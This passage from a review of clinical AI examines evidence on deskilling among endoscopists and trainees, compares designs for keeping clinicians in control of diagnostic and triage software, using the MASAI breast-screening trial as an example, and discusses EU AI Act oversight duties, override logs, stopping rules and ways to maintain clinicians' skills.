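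Germenis also describes a shift from doing a task to supervising it. In a letter that shares the Polish study's title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call a similar change "skill reallocation". An endoscopist who can rely on software to spot polyps might spend less effort watching every frame and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. They argue that this reallocation is harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when the software is absent or wrong.

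This is a reasonable account of what could happen, but van de Sande and colleagues go too far when they say the Polish study shows it already happening. Budzyń and colleagues recorded a fall in one ability and no gain in another. They did not measure how much of the bowel the endoscopists exposed or how well they judged what they found. In a reply printed alongside the letter, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Yuichi Mori, who also worked on the Norwegian trial, say the Polish study was meant to generate hypotheses, not settle the matter.

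In *Deskilling dilemma*, El Tarhouny and Farghaly (2026) write that repeated reliance on outside help makes the prefrontal cortex less active during clinical tasks and reduces the involvement of the hippocampus, which is important for memory. Their paper is an opinion article and contains no measurements of doctors' brains. They acknowledge that there is little systematic evidence on when or how deskilling happens, or whom it affects.

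### Lost skill or lowered effort?

An endoscopist might miss more adenomas because she can no longer recognise them or because she is looking less carefully. The patient is equally badly off either way, but a lost skill would call for practice, whereas a careless search might improve as soon as someone pointed it out.

Researchers could tell the two apart by testing endoscopists with the AI off, telling them their detection is being assessed, and setting a minimum inspection time. If their detection immediately returned to its earlier level, they would still have the skill. If they still missed growths they would once have found, despite trying hard and taking enough time, they would have lost it. Slow recovery over weeks of unassisted practice would also point to lost skill.

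Researchers could test this more finely with recorded colonoscopies. Pausing the video on a polyp and asking endoscopists whether they see anything abnormal would test recognition. Playing it without pauses would also test whether they look in the right place. Researchers would need scores from before the endoscopists used AI, and a comparison group that never used it, because people often improve when they repeat a test.

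The Polish results suggest a habit more than a decision to leave the work to the software. The endoscopists could presumably tell when the software was off, because it marked the screen when it was on. They had no reason to wait for a prompt when it was off, but they may have carried over a less thorough way of searching. If so, detection should fall soon after people start using AI and recover soon after they stop. This would fit both studies, but the month-by-month results that would test it have not been published for either. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which endoscopists would work with and without AI in different orders. Such trials would help separate the effect of AI from the effects of other events, such as the suspension of Polish screening.

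### What trainees learn with AI

The strongest result in favour of learning from AI also comes from Poland and involves the same make of lesion marker. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared three endoscopists who had trained with the software to three who had trained without it. All six had to complete at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. The researchers then examined the first 1,000 colonoscopies each endoscopist performed without AI after training.

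The endoscopists who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of their patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. The AI-trained group also found more patients with sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that are easy to overlook (12.5% compared with 7.1%). Two gastroenterologists, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, had worried in the correspondence on the Polish deskilling study that reliance on AI might lead doctors to miss these lesions.

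Orzeszko and colleagues think that frequent alerts during training taught the endoscopists to inspect the bowel in more detail. Those trained with AI had a median withdrawal time of nine minutes, compared with eight for the others, although the researchers had no withdrawal time for 38% of procedures. The software could teach a trainee what a flat polyp looks like by drawing a box around one she has passed over, provided she was searching for herself and not just waiting for the box.

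The confidence interval for the difference in adenoma detection, 2.9 to 7.6 percentage points, understates the uncertainty because it reflects the 6,000 patients, whereas only three people received each kind of training. Orzeszko and colleagues cite earlier research in which trainees' detection rates ranged from 14% to 36%, so one or two naturally gifted trainees could account for the gap. The study was also retrospective and did not randomize the trainees.

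The Norwegian results are less encouraging. While using AI, the less experienced endoscopists were significantly better at finding polyps, with an odds ratio of 1.43 (1.11 to 1.84). If they had learned from using the AI to see polyps they used to miss, much of this gain should have remained after it was removed. After removal, the odds ratio was 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34), which is consistent with no lasting gain but does not rule out a modest one, so it is uncertain whether they learned anything from the AI.

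A third colonoscopy study, by Okumura and colleagues, followed endoscopists for three years after their hospital introduced software that marks lesions. According to Pedersen and colleagues, unassisted detection did not decline, and endoscopists who already had high detection rates improved faster. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, calls this "a reassuring signal". This finding is the reverse of the Polish pattern, in which the centres with the highest rates lost the most. But as Pedersen and colleagues point out, endoscopists can improve for other reasons over three years, so the study cannot establish that the software caused the improvement.

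The Norwegian trial and Orzeszko's study followed people who already had some skill or trained under close supervision, so they provide little evidence about the main worry, never-skilling. Oettl, Pruneski and colleagues (2026), in *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling*, consider never-skilling a greater long-term threat than the loss of existing skills. El Tarhouny and Farghaly also single out trainees, as do Monteith, Glenn and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and deskilling in medicine*. All three articles are opinion pieces or narrative reviews, and none presents new data on trainees. A direct test would randomly assign beginners to learn with or without AI and later assess all of them without it.

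### The case for upskilling

Oettl and colleagues are nevertheless optimistic about AI that assists doctors. They argue that clinicians practise their reasoning when they decide whether to accept a suggestion, and that deskilling becomes a real concern only when software takes over a whole task. The Polish study is a problem for this view because its lesion-marking software only assisted doctors. If AI caused the fall in detection, skills can suffer even when software doesn't take over a whole task.

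As evidence of upskilling, Oettl and colleagues cite a study of radiology residents who used AI to score lung disease on chest X-rays. The residents made significantly fewer errors, and their agreement with one another was 22% higher. They also remained alert to the software's mistakes. But they got these results while using AI, which can improve residents' scores without making them better at reading X-rays. The improvement would count as upskilling only if it lasted when they worked without the software.

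AI might also help doctors keep their skills by giving them more time for patients and difficult cases. Oettl and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which 238 physicians used one of two AI note-writing tools or neither. One tool reduced the time spent on notes by 9.5% relative to the comparison group, and the other made no significant difference. Doctors using either tool reported less exhaustion. However, saved time improves clinical skill only if doctors use it to practise.

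Oettl and colleagues also compare AI to the calculator, which they say freed mathematicians for harder problems. The comparison works best when nobody needs the old skill to check the new tool. A rough estimate is usually enough to catch a mistake on a calculator, but an endoscopist cannot tell that the software has missed a flat polyp unless she can see it herself.

### Radiology, pathology and language models

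Sánchez searched four databases in July and August 2026 and found direct evidence of skill loss in only one study, the Polish one. The search was selective and missed the Norwegian trial, which had appeared in June, so it may also have missed studies in other specialties. Sánchez also notes that researchers usually design trials to detect benefits and seldom make them large enough to detect harm. The lack of strong evidence for deskilling therefore does little to show that it doesn't happen.

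In radiology, the experiments with wrong or missing prompts show automation bias, but a reader who follows a bad prompt may still read as well as ever without one. In pathology, Monteith and colleagues report a concern that increasing use of AI will leave too few physicians to advance the field and train the next generation. This is a prediction about the workforce, and they give no measurements of pathologists' skills.

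Monteith and colleagues also warn that physicians may keep following a system's biased recommendations when they later work without it. They cite a 2023 paper by Vicente and Matute, *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*. This would be mis-skilling. A hospital that looked only for a general decline in skill could miss it, because a clinician might get worse at only one kind of case.

Language models could cause the same problem if students learn from faulty explanations. In an evaluation described by Sánchez, clinical experts judged 56.0% of GPT-4's summaries of 184 diseases good enough for teaching, 28.3% partly deficient and 15.8% inadequate. The summaries covered topics such as who gets each disease and how it appears. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and newer models may do better, but beginners are least able to tell a good summary from a bad one.

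Zhou mentions a preprint on essay writing, in which people who used ChatGPT showed less brain activity than those who worked without AI. This is at most indirect evidence about doctors, and lower brain activity during a task doesn't mean someone has lost the ability to do it. The Pakistani trial of physicians who received faulty advice from ChatGPT tested diagnosis, but also while the advice was available. To measure skill loss, researchers would need doctors to diagnose a set of cases without AI, use a language model in their daily work for some months, and then diagnose a comparable set without AI. A control group would need to diagnose both sets without using the model in between.

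## How is human control built into diagnosis and triage?

Hospitals can do little to make their doctors less prone to automation bias, but they decide what a doctor sees, in what order, and who else reviews the case. Most arrangements in use follow one of five designs, and some services combine them.

| Design | Order of events | Who can stop an error |
|---|---|---|
| AI first | Software shows a finding, then a clinician accepts or rejects it | The clinician |
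| Clinician commits first | A clinician records a reading, sees the software's output, then keeps or changes the reading | The clinician, who looks twice if the two disagree |
| AI as second reader | A clinician and the software read separately, and a third person settles disagreements | The clinician, or the third person if the two disagree |
| AI sorts cases | Software scores each case, and the score sets how many people look or how soon | Whoever reads the case, and whoever sets the cut-off |
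| AI decides alone | Software issues the result, and clinicians see only the patients it refers | Staff who monitor the service and can switch the software off |

### AI first, then a clinician confirms

This design is easy to install because the software only adds its output to a screen that clinicians already use. German researchers are developing such a system for tele-emergency physicians, who advise ambulance crews remotely. In *Artificial Intelligence in Prehospital Tele-Emergency Medicine*, Durdova, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) describe how the physician enters data such as temperature, blood pressure and allergies. The software suggests diagnoses, treatments and a suitable hospital, and the physician makes every decision.

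The physician can reject any suggestion, but the design doesn't require her to form her own view first. In experiments, even very experienced clinicians often follow wrong advice. During an ambulance call, she also has little time to check the suggestions.

The design works better when an output is quick to check, such as the box a lesion marker draws. Sánchez cites two randomised trials of such software. In one, with 685 patients, the adenoma detection rate was 54.8% with the software and 40.4% without it. In the other, with 1,058 patients, the rate was 29.1% with the software and 20.3% without it. Neither trial measured whether fewer patients later developed bowel cancer.

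### The clinician commits before seeing the AI

Here the clinician examines the patient or the images and records a reading before the software shows its own. If the two readings differ, she looks again and decides whether to change hers. Sánchez describes a similar ideal, "calibrated reliance", in which clinicians form hypotheses first, treat the software's output as one piece of evidence and check any disagreement.

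The system should lock the first reading once the clinician has entered it. Otherwise a hurried radiologist could copy the software's result and record it as her own opinion. A locked entry also lets the hospital compare her first reading with the software's advice and her final decision.

The main drawback of having doctors commit to an answer first is the time it takes, because every case still needs a full unaided reading. A doctor who has recorded an answer may also defend it against good advice. The design doesn't suit every task either. An endoscopist would have to inspect the bowel twice, and a sepsis alert is most useful when nobody has yet thought about the patient. Committing first plausibly reduces automation bias, but this still needs a direct test, such as the comparison Xu and colleagues have proposed.

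### AI as a second reader

In this design, software replaces one of the two radiologists who usually read each breast screening examination in Europe. The remaining radiologist reads the images without seeing the software's result. If both find nothing, the woman gets a normal result. If only one of them finds something suspicious, another person or a meeting of radiologists decides.

The benefit depends on whether the two readers miss different cancers. Suppose the radiologist misses 25% of cancers and the software misses 20%. If their errors are unrelated, both will miss only 5% of cancers. If the radiologist misses every cancer that the software misses, both will miss 20%. The true figure probably lies in between, because some cancers are too faint for either to detect. The third person can also wrongly dismiss a cancer that only one reader found.

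In this design, the radiologist can no longer clear a woman by herself if the software has flagged the images, and the software cannot recall anyone by itself.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes two studies that added AI to a single human reading, one of 55,581 women in Sweden and one of 15,953 in Hungary. In both, AI and a single reader found 4% to 5% more cancers than double reading without AI. In the Swedish study, the software sent examinations above a certain score to a meeting where two radiologists could see its findings.

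### AI sorts cases into lighter or heavier review

The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested this design in routine breast screening at four sites between April 2021 and December 2022. According to Hernström and colleagues, each examination in the AI group went through these steps:

1. The software gave the examination a risk score from 1 to 10, on a scale meant to put about a tenth of examinations at each score.
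2. Examinations with scores of 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those with a score of 10 went to two. The software added a special flag to roughly the top 1%.
3. The radiologists could see the score in their list of cases and on the monitor.
4. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas. It hid these marks at first, and the radiologists had instructions to turn them on at the end of their reading.
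5. The radiologist cleared the woman, recalled her for more tests or referred the case to a meeting of two radiologists. The instructions were to recall women with the special flag unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

MASAI combined sorting with part of the commit-first design, because the radiologists knew the overall score from the start but saw the marks last. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each examination without AI. The trial randomised 105,934 women and excluded 19 from the analysis.

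| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms among those recalled | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Screening detected 29% more cancers in the AI group, with 44% less reading work and almost the same number of false alarms. But a higher detection rate doesn't always benefit patients, since some cancers found at screening would never have caused harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds after a normal result.

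Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that the interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. Before the trial, the researchers decided to count AI-supported screening as non-inferior if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more. The result met that standard but did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis.

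Part of the benefit may come from telling radiologists the score. Hernström and colleagues call this a "beneficial bias", because a high score should make radiologists search harder and a low one should make them less likely to recall healthy women. But they may also search less carefully when a woman with cancer gets a low score, as the NHS readers may have done when no prompt appeared. The interval-cancer result suggests that any such harm did not outweigh the benefits in this programme.

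MASAI tested the scores, the marks and the instructions together, so it can't show which of them helped. The radiologists also knew which women were in the AI group and may have read their images more carefully. Differences in skill are a less likely explanation, because the radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's images to read. The increase in detection was 20% among the first 80,000 women and 29% in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists learned to use the software and came to trust it more. More trust helps when the software is right but could make its errors harder to catch.

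At least one radiologist read every woman's images, and AJMC's *AI-Supported Mammography Caught More Cancers During Screening* (2026) presents the trial as evidence that AI can reduce radiologists' work without replacing them. But about 92% of the women in the AI group had one reader instead of two, and no radiologist reviewed the choice of one reader case by case, although a strict physician-in-the-loop rule would require it. Whoever set the cut-off for a second reading controlled that choice. Moving the cut-off from 10 to 9 would have given roughly another tenth of women a second reader.

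*Equitable impact of an AI-driven breast cancer screening workflow* (Louis, Wakelin and colleagues, 2026) points out that the saving in work would not carry over to the United States, where screening normally uses a single reader, so there is no routine second reading to remove.

Software can sort acute stroke cases by urgency. Sánchez describes a trial at four stroke centres in which software checked brain scans for a blocked large artery and alerted the team through a secure group message. The centres began using the system at different times, so the researchers could compare care before and after its introduction. Among 243 treated patients, the procedure to remove the clot began about 11 minutes sooner with the system. The trial was too small to show whether patients recovered better, and some of the time saved may have come from the group messaging.

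The stroke alert speeds up care for patients it flags and leaves the usual process in place for everyone else. If the software misses a blocked artery, the patient should still get the care that the hospital gave before, as long as staff do not treat the lack of an alert as reassurance. MASAI's score carries a different risk, because women with low scores lost the safeguard of a second reader.

### AI decides alone within set limits

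Software for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, can issue a result without a specialist looking at the images. Sánchez reports a trial of one such system in 900 people with diabetes. It detected the disease in 87.2% of those who had it and correctly cleared 90.7% of those who did not. Both results met the targets the researchers had agreed in advance with the US Food and Drug Administration.

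Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people with this system and 200 of them have the disease. The software would refer about 249 people to a specialist, including 74 without the disease. It would clear the other 751, including about 26 who have it. The specialist could correct the false alarms but would not see the 26 people whose disease the software missed.

People control this design by deciding beforehand which patients the software may assess, which disease it looks for, and what it does with images it can't read. Staff can also stop using it, but they are unlikely to notice a mistake about an individual patient. The design is more defensible for retinopathy than for many other conditions because the disease usually worsens slowly and regular screening gives the software another chance to find it. An autonomous system that cleared patients with chest pain would not have that chance.

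### Safeguards for patients ranked low

Durdova and colleagues cite research in which people generally accepted AI for diagnosis but rejected it for triage, where they trusted humans more. One reason may be that patients can ask for a second opinion if they disagree with a doctor's diagnosis, but may not know when software has moved them down a queue.

#### Random audit

In a random audit, clinicians fully review a sample of the cases that the software ranked low. The sample has to be random because staff who check only cases just below the cut-off will miss seriously ill patients whom the software scored far below it. Auditors should also not know the score, since a low one might influence them.

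An audit needs enough cases because serious errors can be rare. Suppose one in every 1,000 low-ranked mammograms shows a cancer that the usual reader missed but an auditor could find. A sample of 300 would have a 26% chance of including at least one such mammogram, and a 95% chance would require about 3,000. In MASAI, auditing 5% of the mammograms that had a single reader would have added about 2,400 readings and reduced the saving in work from 44% to 42%. That seems a reasonable amount of extra work to find missed cancers before they cause symptoms.

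An audit can't find cancers that the auditor would miss too. To find these, a programme has to follow women over time and compare later diagnoses with their original scores. MASAI counted interval cancers over about two years, which is too slow to be the only safeguard.

#### Time limits

A time limit guarantees that somebody looks at every case by a certain point, whatever its rank. Without one, higher-ranked arrivals can keep pushing a patient back. Suppose a department's radiologists read 20 scans an hour and a patient's scan has 190 ahead of it. If no more arrive, they will reach it in nine and a half hours. If 15 new scans an hour enter the queue above it, they will take 38 hours, and if 20 an hour do, they will never reach it. Computer scientists call this starvation, and one standard solution is to raise a job's priority the longer it has waited.

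A hospital could do the same by moving a scan to the front of the queue after a limit of, say, 12 hours, though this may delay a more urgent scan. If scans regularly reach the limit, the department needs more staff or fewer scans rather than better software.

#### Escalation by staff or patients

Escalation lets a person raise a patient's priority because of information the software does not have. If a nurse notices that a patient with a low sepsis score looks grey and confused, she should be able to bring a doctor to the bedside without having to wait for the score to rise or prove that the software is wrong.

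Patients can start an escalation too. In MASAI, radiologists could recall a woman because of symptoms she had reported, and this accounted for 169 of the 1,110 recalls in the AI group. Radiologists could also refer any difficult case to a meeting, whatever its score. A similar right to escalate would help patients in an emergency department, but only if staff tell them whom to call when they get worse. Patients who are unconscious, alone or unable to speak the staff's language are the least likely to use it, so it cannot replace audits and time limits.

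### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act gives human oversight some legal force, mainly for "high-risk" systems, which include many AI medical devices. It assigns separate duties to the providers that make these systems and the deployers that use them, such as hospitals.

Article 14 applies to providers. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, they must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Providers can build in the safeguards themselves or specify steps for the hospital to take. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

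- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop the system safely with a button or similar procedure.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require a doctor to review every output. An autonomous retinopathy system could probably comply if trained staff could monitor it and switch it off. For certain biometric identification systems, two competent people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but the Act sets no such rule for a diagnosis.

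Article 14's clause on automation bias is weak because it requires only that people be able to remain aware of the problem. The Pakistani trial showed that even physicians trained in AI can follow wrong advice. Hiding the output until the doctor has recorded her own reading would do more to reduce automation bias, but Article 14 does not specifically require providers to do this.

Article 26 applies to hospitals and other deployers. According to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, they must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and report risks or incidents. They must also keep logs for at least six months. *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024), a guide by the law firm Steptoe, adds that deployers must suspend use of a system that presents a risk.

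IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, warns that an organisational chart doesn't prove oversight exists. It recommends being able to show who reviews the system, what authority that person has, what triggers an intervention, where problems are escalated and what happened when the system behaved abnormally. A hospital could use this as a checklist for a sepsis alert, and it lacks effective control if it can't name who may switch the alert off overnight.

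None of these duties yet applies to AI in medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. Freshfields, a law firm, gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation, including medical devices. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* gives 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists separately in Annex III. These uses include triaging emergency patients, so some triage tools may have to comply earlier than other medical software.

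Some systems may have more time to comply. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, another law firm's summary, describes a grace period under Article 111(2) for certain systems already on the market when the duties begin to apply. A timeline by the Future of Privacy Forum, FPF (2026), shows August 2030 as the deadline for systems intended for public authorities, which could matter for public hospitals.

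The duties may also change before they apply. The Omnibus allows the Commission to limit particular requirements where product safety law already gives equal protection, which could affect medical devices. It has also softened the Act's general rule on AI literacy, so that providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient. Until 2028, hospitals that want the oversight described in Articles 14 and 26 will mostly have to ask for it in their contracts.

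### Override rights and logs

A hospital should protect clinicians from penalties for overriding software and make it as easy to reject a recommendation as to accept it. Letting clinicians pick a reason from a short list, with options such as "poor image" or "known old finding", would take little time and give the hospital useful information.

In MASAI, radiologists often overrode the software. It gave its special flag to 655 examinations, and radiologists were instructed to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 38.9% of them, or about 255. Recalling the other 400 would have increased recalls in the AI group by more than a third. Hernström and colleagues conclude that it is important for radiologists to make the final decision, because they kept false alarms low.

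The override rate alone does not show whether the radiologists were right about those 400 women. Judging that requires knowing how many of them turned out to have cancer. The same problem affects any hospital that tracks disagreement with its software. If two doctors each receive 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong, and each overrides 50, their override rates are identical even if one doctor caught every error and the other caught none.

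| | Wrong recommendations overridden | Correct recommendations overridden | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | 40 | 10 | 20 |
| Doctor B | 5 | 45 | 90 |

Both doctors have an override rate of 5%. Doctor A reduces the number of errors from 50 to 20, while Doctor B raises it to 90. A manager who saw only the rate would think they were equally good at supervising the software.

A very low override rate is ambiguous too, because the software could be excellent or doctors could be approving its advice without thinking. A hospital can learn more from changes over time. If overrides suddenly double after a software update, something has probably changed in the system, and someone should investigate. If they fall steadily while the software and the patients stay the same, doctors may be growing complacent. Sánchez proposes testing disagreement and override rates as safety indicators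 but notes they still need validation.

Override logs also leave out the software's silent errors. If a doctor sees the software's advice before forming her own view, the log will record agreement even when she would have read the case differently without it. The commit-first design avoids this by recording her reading before she sees the advice. The hospital can then count how often the advice turned a wrong reading into a right one, and how often it did the reverse.

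To make these comparisons, a hospital should record the software's version, its output, when the clinician saw it, the final decision and, later, what was actually wrong with the patient. It also has to keep these records for long enough. The AI Act requires less. Article 26, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, covers automatically generated logs under the deployer's control, which may not include the doctor's decision. The Act requires a retention period that suits the system's purpose, but its six-month minimum would be too short for breast screening, where an interval cancer may appear two years later.

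### Stopping rules

A stopping rule specifies in advance which results will make a hospital switch a system off and who has the authority to do so. Without one, staff may dismiss each bad result as an exception, and a poor system can stay in use for years, as the first version of Epic's sepsis model did.

A lower threshold for suspending the software detects a real problem sooner but causes more false alarms. Suppose a programme audits 1,000 low-ranked scans every month and normally finds one serious miss. If it suspends the software after any month with four or more misses, chance alone will trigger a suspension about once every four years. If the true rate of misses triples, the rule will detect this after about three months on average. A threshold of three would detect the same change in under two months, but it would also suspend a sound system about once a year. The lower threshold makes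 sense if the programme can easily return to its old way of working.

MASAI had this kind of fallback. When the software failed to analyse 342 examinations, radiologists gave them standard double reading. They could do this because they were still doing standard readings every week for the trial's comparison group. A programme that had used AI for years and cut its staff to match the smaller workload might have nobody to do the second readings.

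## How can clinicians' skills be kept up?

A hospital can safely switch off a faulty AI system only if its staff can still do the work without it. The WMA's clause on maintaining competence lists several measures but doesn't specify how often to use them. No clinical trial has shown that any strategy prevents deskilling, according to VietNamNet's *AI có làm 'thoái hóa kỹ năng' bác sĩ?*, a news summary of the evidence. The frequencies in this table are therefore only suggestions.

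| Measure | Who arranges it | Possible frequency | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring unassisted performance | The department | Before AI arrives, then yearly | Record-keeping, or time spent on a test |
| Practice with AI off | The department | A block of several weeks a year | Findings that AI would have added |
| Simulation refreshers | The hospital or specialty college | Twice a year | Time away from patients |
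| Committing to a judgement first | The department and the software supplier | Every case, or a fixed share | A full unaided reading each time |
| Protected unaided work for trainees | The training programme | Weekly | Slower work and supervisors' time |
| Failover drills | The department and IT staff | Yearly, and after any cut in staff | A shift of slower work |

### The European endoscopy curriculum

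The *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, published by the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ESGE), covers what a department needs before it adopts AI, what its staff should learn, and how to keep using AI well afterwards. Experts agreed on it through a Delphi process, in which a panel votes on draft statements over several rounds. The curriculum's six key recommendations are basic competency in standard endoscopy, knowledge of AI principles, AI literacy programmes, recognition of cognitive biases, avoidance of over-reliance, and continuous monitoring of performance indicators as AI comes into use.

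Basic competency and monitoring bear most directly on unaided skill. Endoscopists who become competent before they use AI avoid never-skilling, but they can still lose the skill later. Monitoring could reveal that loss if the department tracks detection rates separately for procedures with and without AI. Otherwise, an endoscopist's overall rate could stay the same while her own detection declined, because the software would find what she missed.

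The Delphi process shows that experts think these steps are sensible. It is still unknown whether endoscopists who follow the curriculum keep their skills better than those who don't.

### Measuring performance without AI

Sánchez concludes that researchers should measure clinicians' performance directly, with and without AI. Hospitals need the same information because they can't otherwise tell whether any of the other methods for keeping up skills is working.

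Norway already has most of what is needed to measure how well endoscopists detect polyps without AI. The trial by Pedersen and colleagues used data from Gastronet, the national endoscopy registry, which records whether an endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 mm. The endoscopist estimates the size during the procedure by comparing the polyp with an instrument, without waiting for a pathology report. A registry that also recorded whether AI was on could provide unassisted detection rates at almost no extra cost.

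Chance variation is a bigger obstacle. Suppose an endoscopist's true unassisted detection rate falls from 28.4% to 22.4%, as the average did in the Polish study. Her department would need about 820 unassisted procedures from before AI and another 820 from afterwards to have an 80% chance of detecting that fall statistically. If she did 50 a year without AI, the second set would take her more than 16 years. Ten endoscopists working at the same rate could complete it together in less than two years.

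The Norwegian results show how much individual rates can vary. One experienced endoscopist found polyps in 14.3% of patients before using AI and 27.7% after it was removed. Another's rate fell from 36.1% to 28.5%. Chance could explain either change, so a manager who praised the first endoscopist and sent the second for retraining might be wrong about both.

A department should therefore judge unassisted detection for its clinicians as a group. To assess individuals, it could use a test set of recorded cases with known diagnoses. Everyone would see the same cases, and the set could contain far more lesions than an ordinary day's work. However, people may concentrate harder during a test than on a busy afternoon.

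Whichever method a department chooses, it has to collect the first results before it starts using AI. It should also use the results to offer help, because endoscopists who expect a penalty for a low rate will try to avoid difficult patients on days without AI.

### Practice with AI off

Turning the software off for some sessions is the simplest way to give clinicians practice, but evidence from Poland suggests it may not preserve their skills. In the months analysed after AI was introduced, endoscopists did 47% of their colonoscopies without it, yet their unassisted detection rate fell by six percentage points. If AI caused the fall, doing nearly half their work unaided did not prevent it, and doing a tenth unaided seems unlikely to work better.

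The Norwegian endoscopists, whose detection did not fall significantly, had stopped using AI altogether before the final measurements. If that break explains the difference, a continuous block without AI would be better than scattered days. An endoscopist who does 500 colonoscopies a year would take about five weeks to do 50. No trial has compared blocks with scattered days, and five weeks may be too short.

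### What AI-off practice costs patients

Having clinicians practice with AI turned off costs the hospital little money, but they may miss findings in some patients that they would have caught with AI. How many they miss depends on how much AI improves detection.

One of the larger estimates comes from the randomised trial of 685 patients in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. According to Sánchez, the gain was mostly in small adenomas. The share of patients found to have an adenoma of 5 mm or less rose from 26.5% to 33.7%, and the share with one of 6 to 9 mm rose from 5.8% to 10.6%.

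An endoscopist who does 500 colonoscopies a year might do 50 of them without AI to stay in practice. If AI would have raised detection by 14.4 percentage points, about seven fewer of those 50 patients would have an adenoma found. If the AI were down for 25 of her other procedures, and lack of practice had lowered her detection rate by six percentage points, as the Polish result might suggest, about 1.5 fewer of those 25 patients would have an adenoma found.

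She would therefore give up about seven detections to save at most 1.5, and she would save that many only if practice prevented all loss of skill. Preparing for outages would justify the practice on its own only if the AI were down for at least about 120 procedures, nearly a quarter of her yearly total. These figures are illustrative. They come from studies with different patients and endoscopists, and do not predict the results at any one hospital.

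In routine use, AI may improve detection much less. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17,604 colonoscopies from before and after a hospital in Wenzhou, China, installed lesion-marking software. The adenoma detection rate was about two percentage points higher with AI, but advanced adenomas were found no more often. The study was retrospective, so other changes at the hospital may have affected the result.

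The table applies four estimates of AI's benefit to the same 50 colonoscopies. The Norwegian figures are for polyps of at least 5 mm instead of adenomas.

| Source of the estimate | Detection without AI | Detection with AI | Fewer patients with a finding if AI is off for 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 685-patient trial, in Sánchez | 40.4% | 54.8% | About 7 |
| Pedersen and colleagues, less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | About 4 |
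| Zhang and colleagues | 27.3% | 29.5% | About 1 |
| Pedersen and colleagues, experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | None |

If AI gives experienced endoscopists no benefit, as in the Norwegian trial, they can practise without it and patients will be no worse off. Even a small gain in skill would then justify the practice. But the department would also have little reason to switch the software on for them, and leaving it off would keep them in practice without any special arrangement. The trial was too small to rule out a slight benefit from AI. If the benefit were at the upper end of the trial's confidence interval, doing 50 procedures without AI would mean missing a finding in about one more patient.

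In Wenzhou, AI significantly improved detection among endoscopists with long experience but not among those with less, the reverse of the Norwegian pattern. A hospital therefore can't assume that AI helps only beginners, and each department would have to estimate the benefit for its own staff before deciding how much practice it could justify.

#### Can better oversight justify the cost?

Practicing with AI off might also make the endoscopist better at colonoscopies with AI on. In the example based on the 685-patient trial, she does 425 colonoscopies a year with AI, 50 without it for practice and 25 without it during outages. Practice would have to raise detection in the 425 by about 1.3 percentage points to make up for the remaining loss. It might do so if it kept her alert to flat polyps that the software doesn't mark.

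The Polish results make that modest improvement plausible, because detection with AI was no higher than it had been before AI was introduced. But no study has measured whether practicing without AI improves AI-assisted work. The need to train new endoscopists could also justify such practice, because teachers who have lost the skill of finding polyps can't pass it on.

#### What patients should know

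The patients who go without AI bear the disadvantages, while most of the benefit goes to others. Still, an American endoscopist who leaves lesion-marking software off is not going against the American Gastroenterology Association's advice. *The utility of artificial intelligence in visualization of pediatric gastrointestinal mucosa* reports that the association decided in April 2025 to make no recommendation for or against the software, because its benefits and drawbacks were closely balanced.

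A hospital that normally uses AI should tell patients when it plans to care for them without it and why, and let them choose to have it used. The WMA wants patients to be able to refuse AI where feasible. Patients asked to go without AI so that doctors can keep up their skills should have at least as much choice.

The department could also preserve much of AI's benefit for the patient by showing the software's marks on a second screen that the endoscopist can't see. A trained nurse would watch it and speak up if the endoscopist moved past a marked polyp. The endoscopist might relax because she knew somebody was watching, so a trial would need to check whether she still got useful practice.

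### Simulation refreshers

Simulation avoids that drawback. An endoscopist can search recorded colonoscopies for polyps, and a ward team can treat a mannequin that develops sepsis without setting off the alert. Instructors can also include far more of the cases that matter, such as cancers the hospital's software has missed.

They should base feedback on an independent diagnosis, such as a biopsy result, so that clinicians don't rehearse the software's errors.

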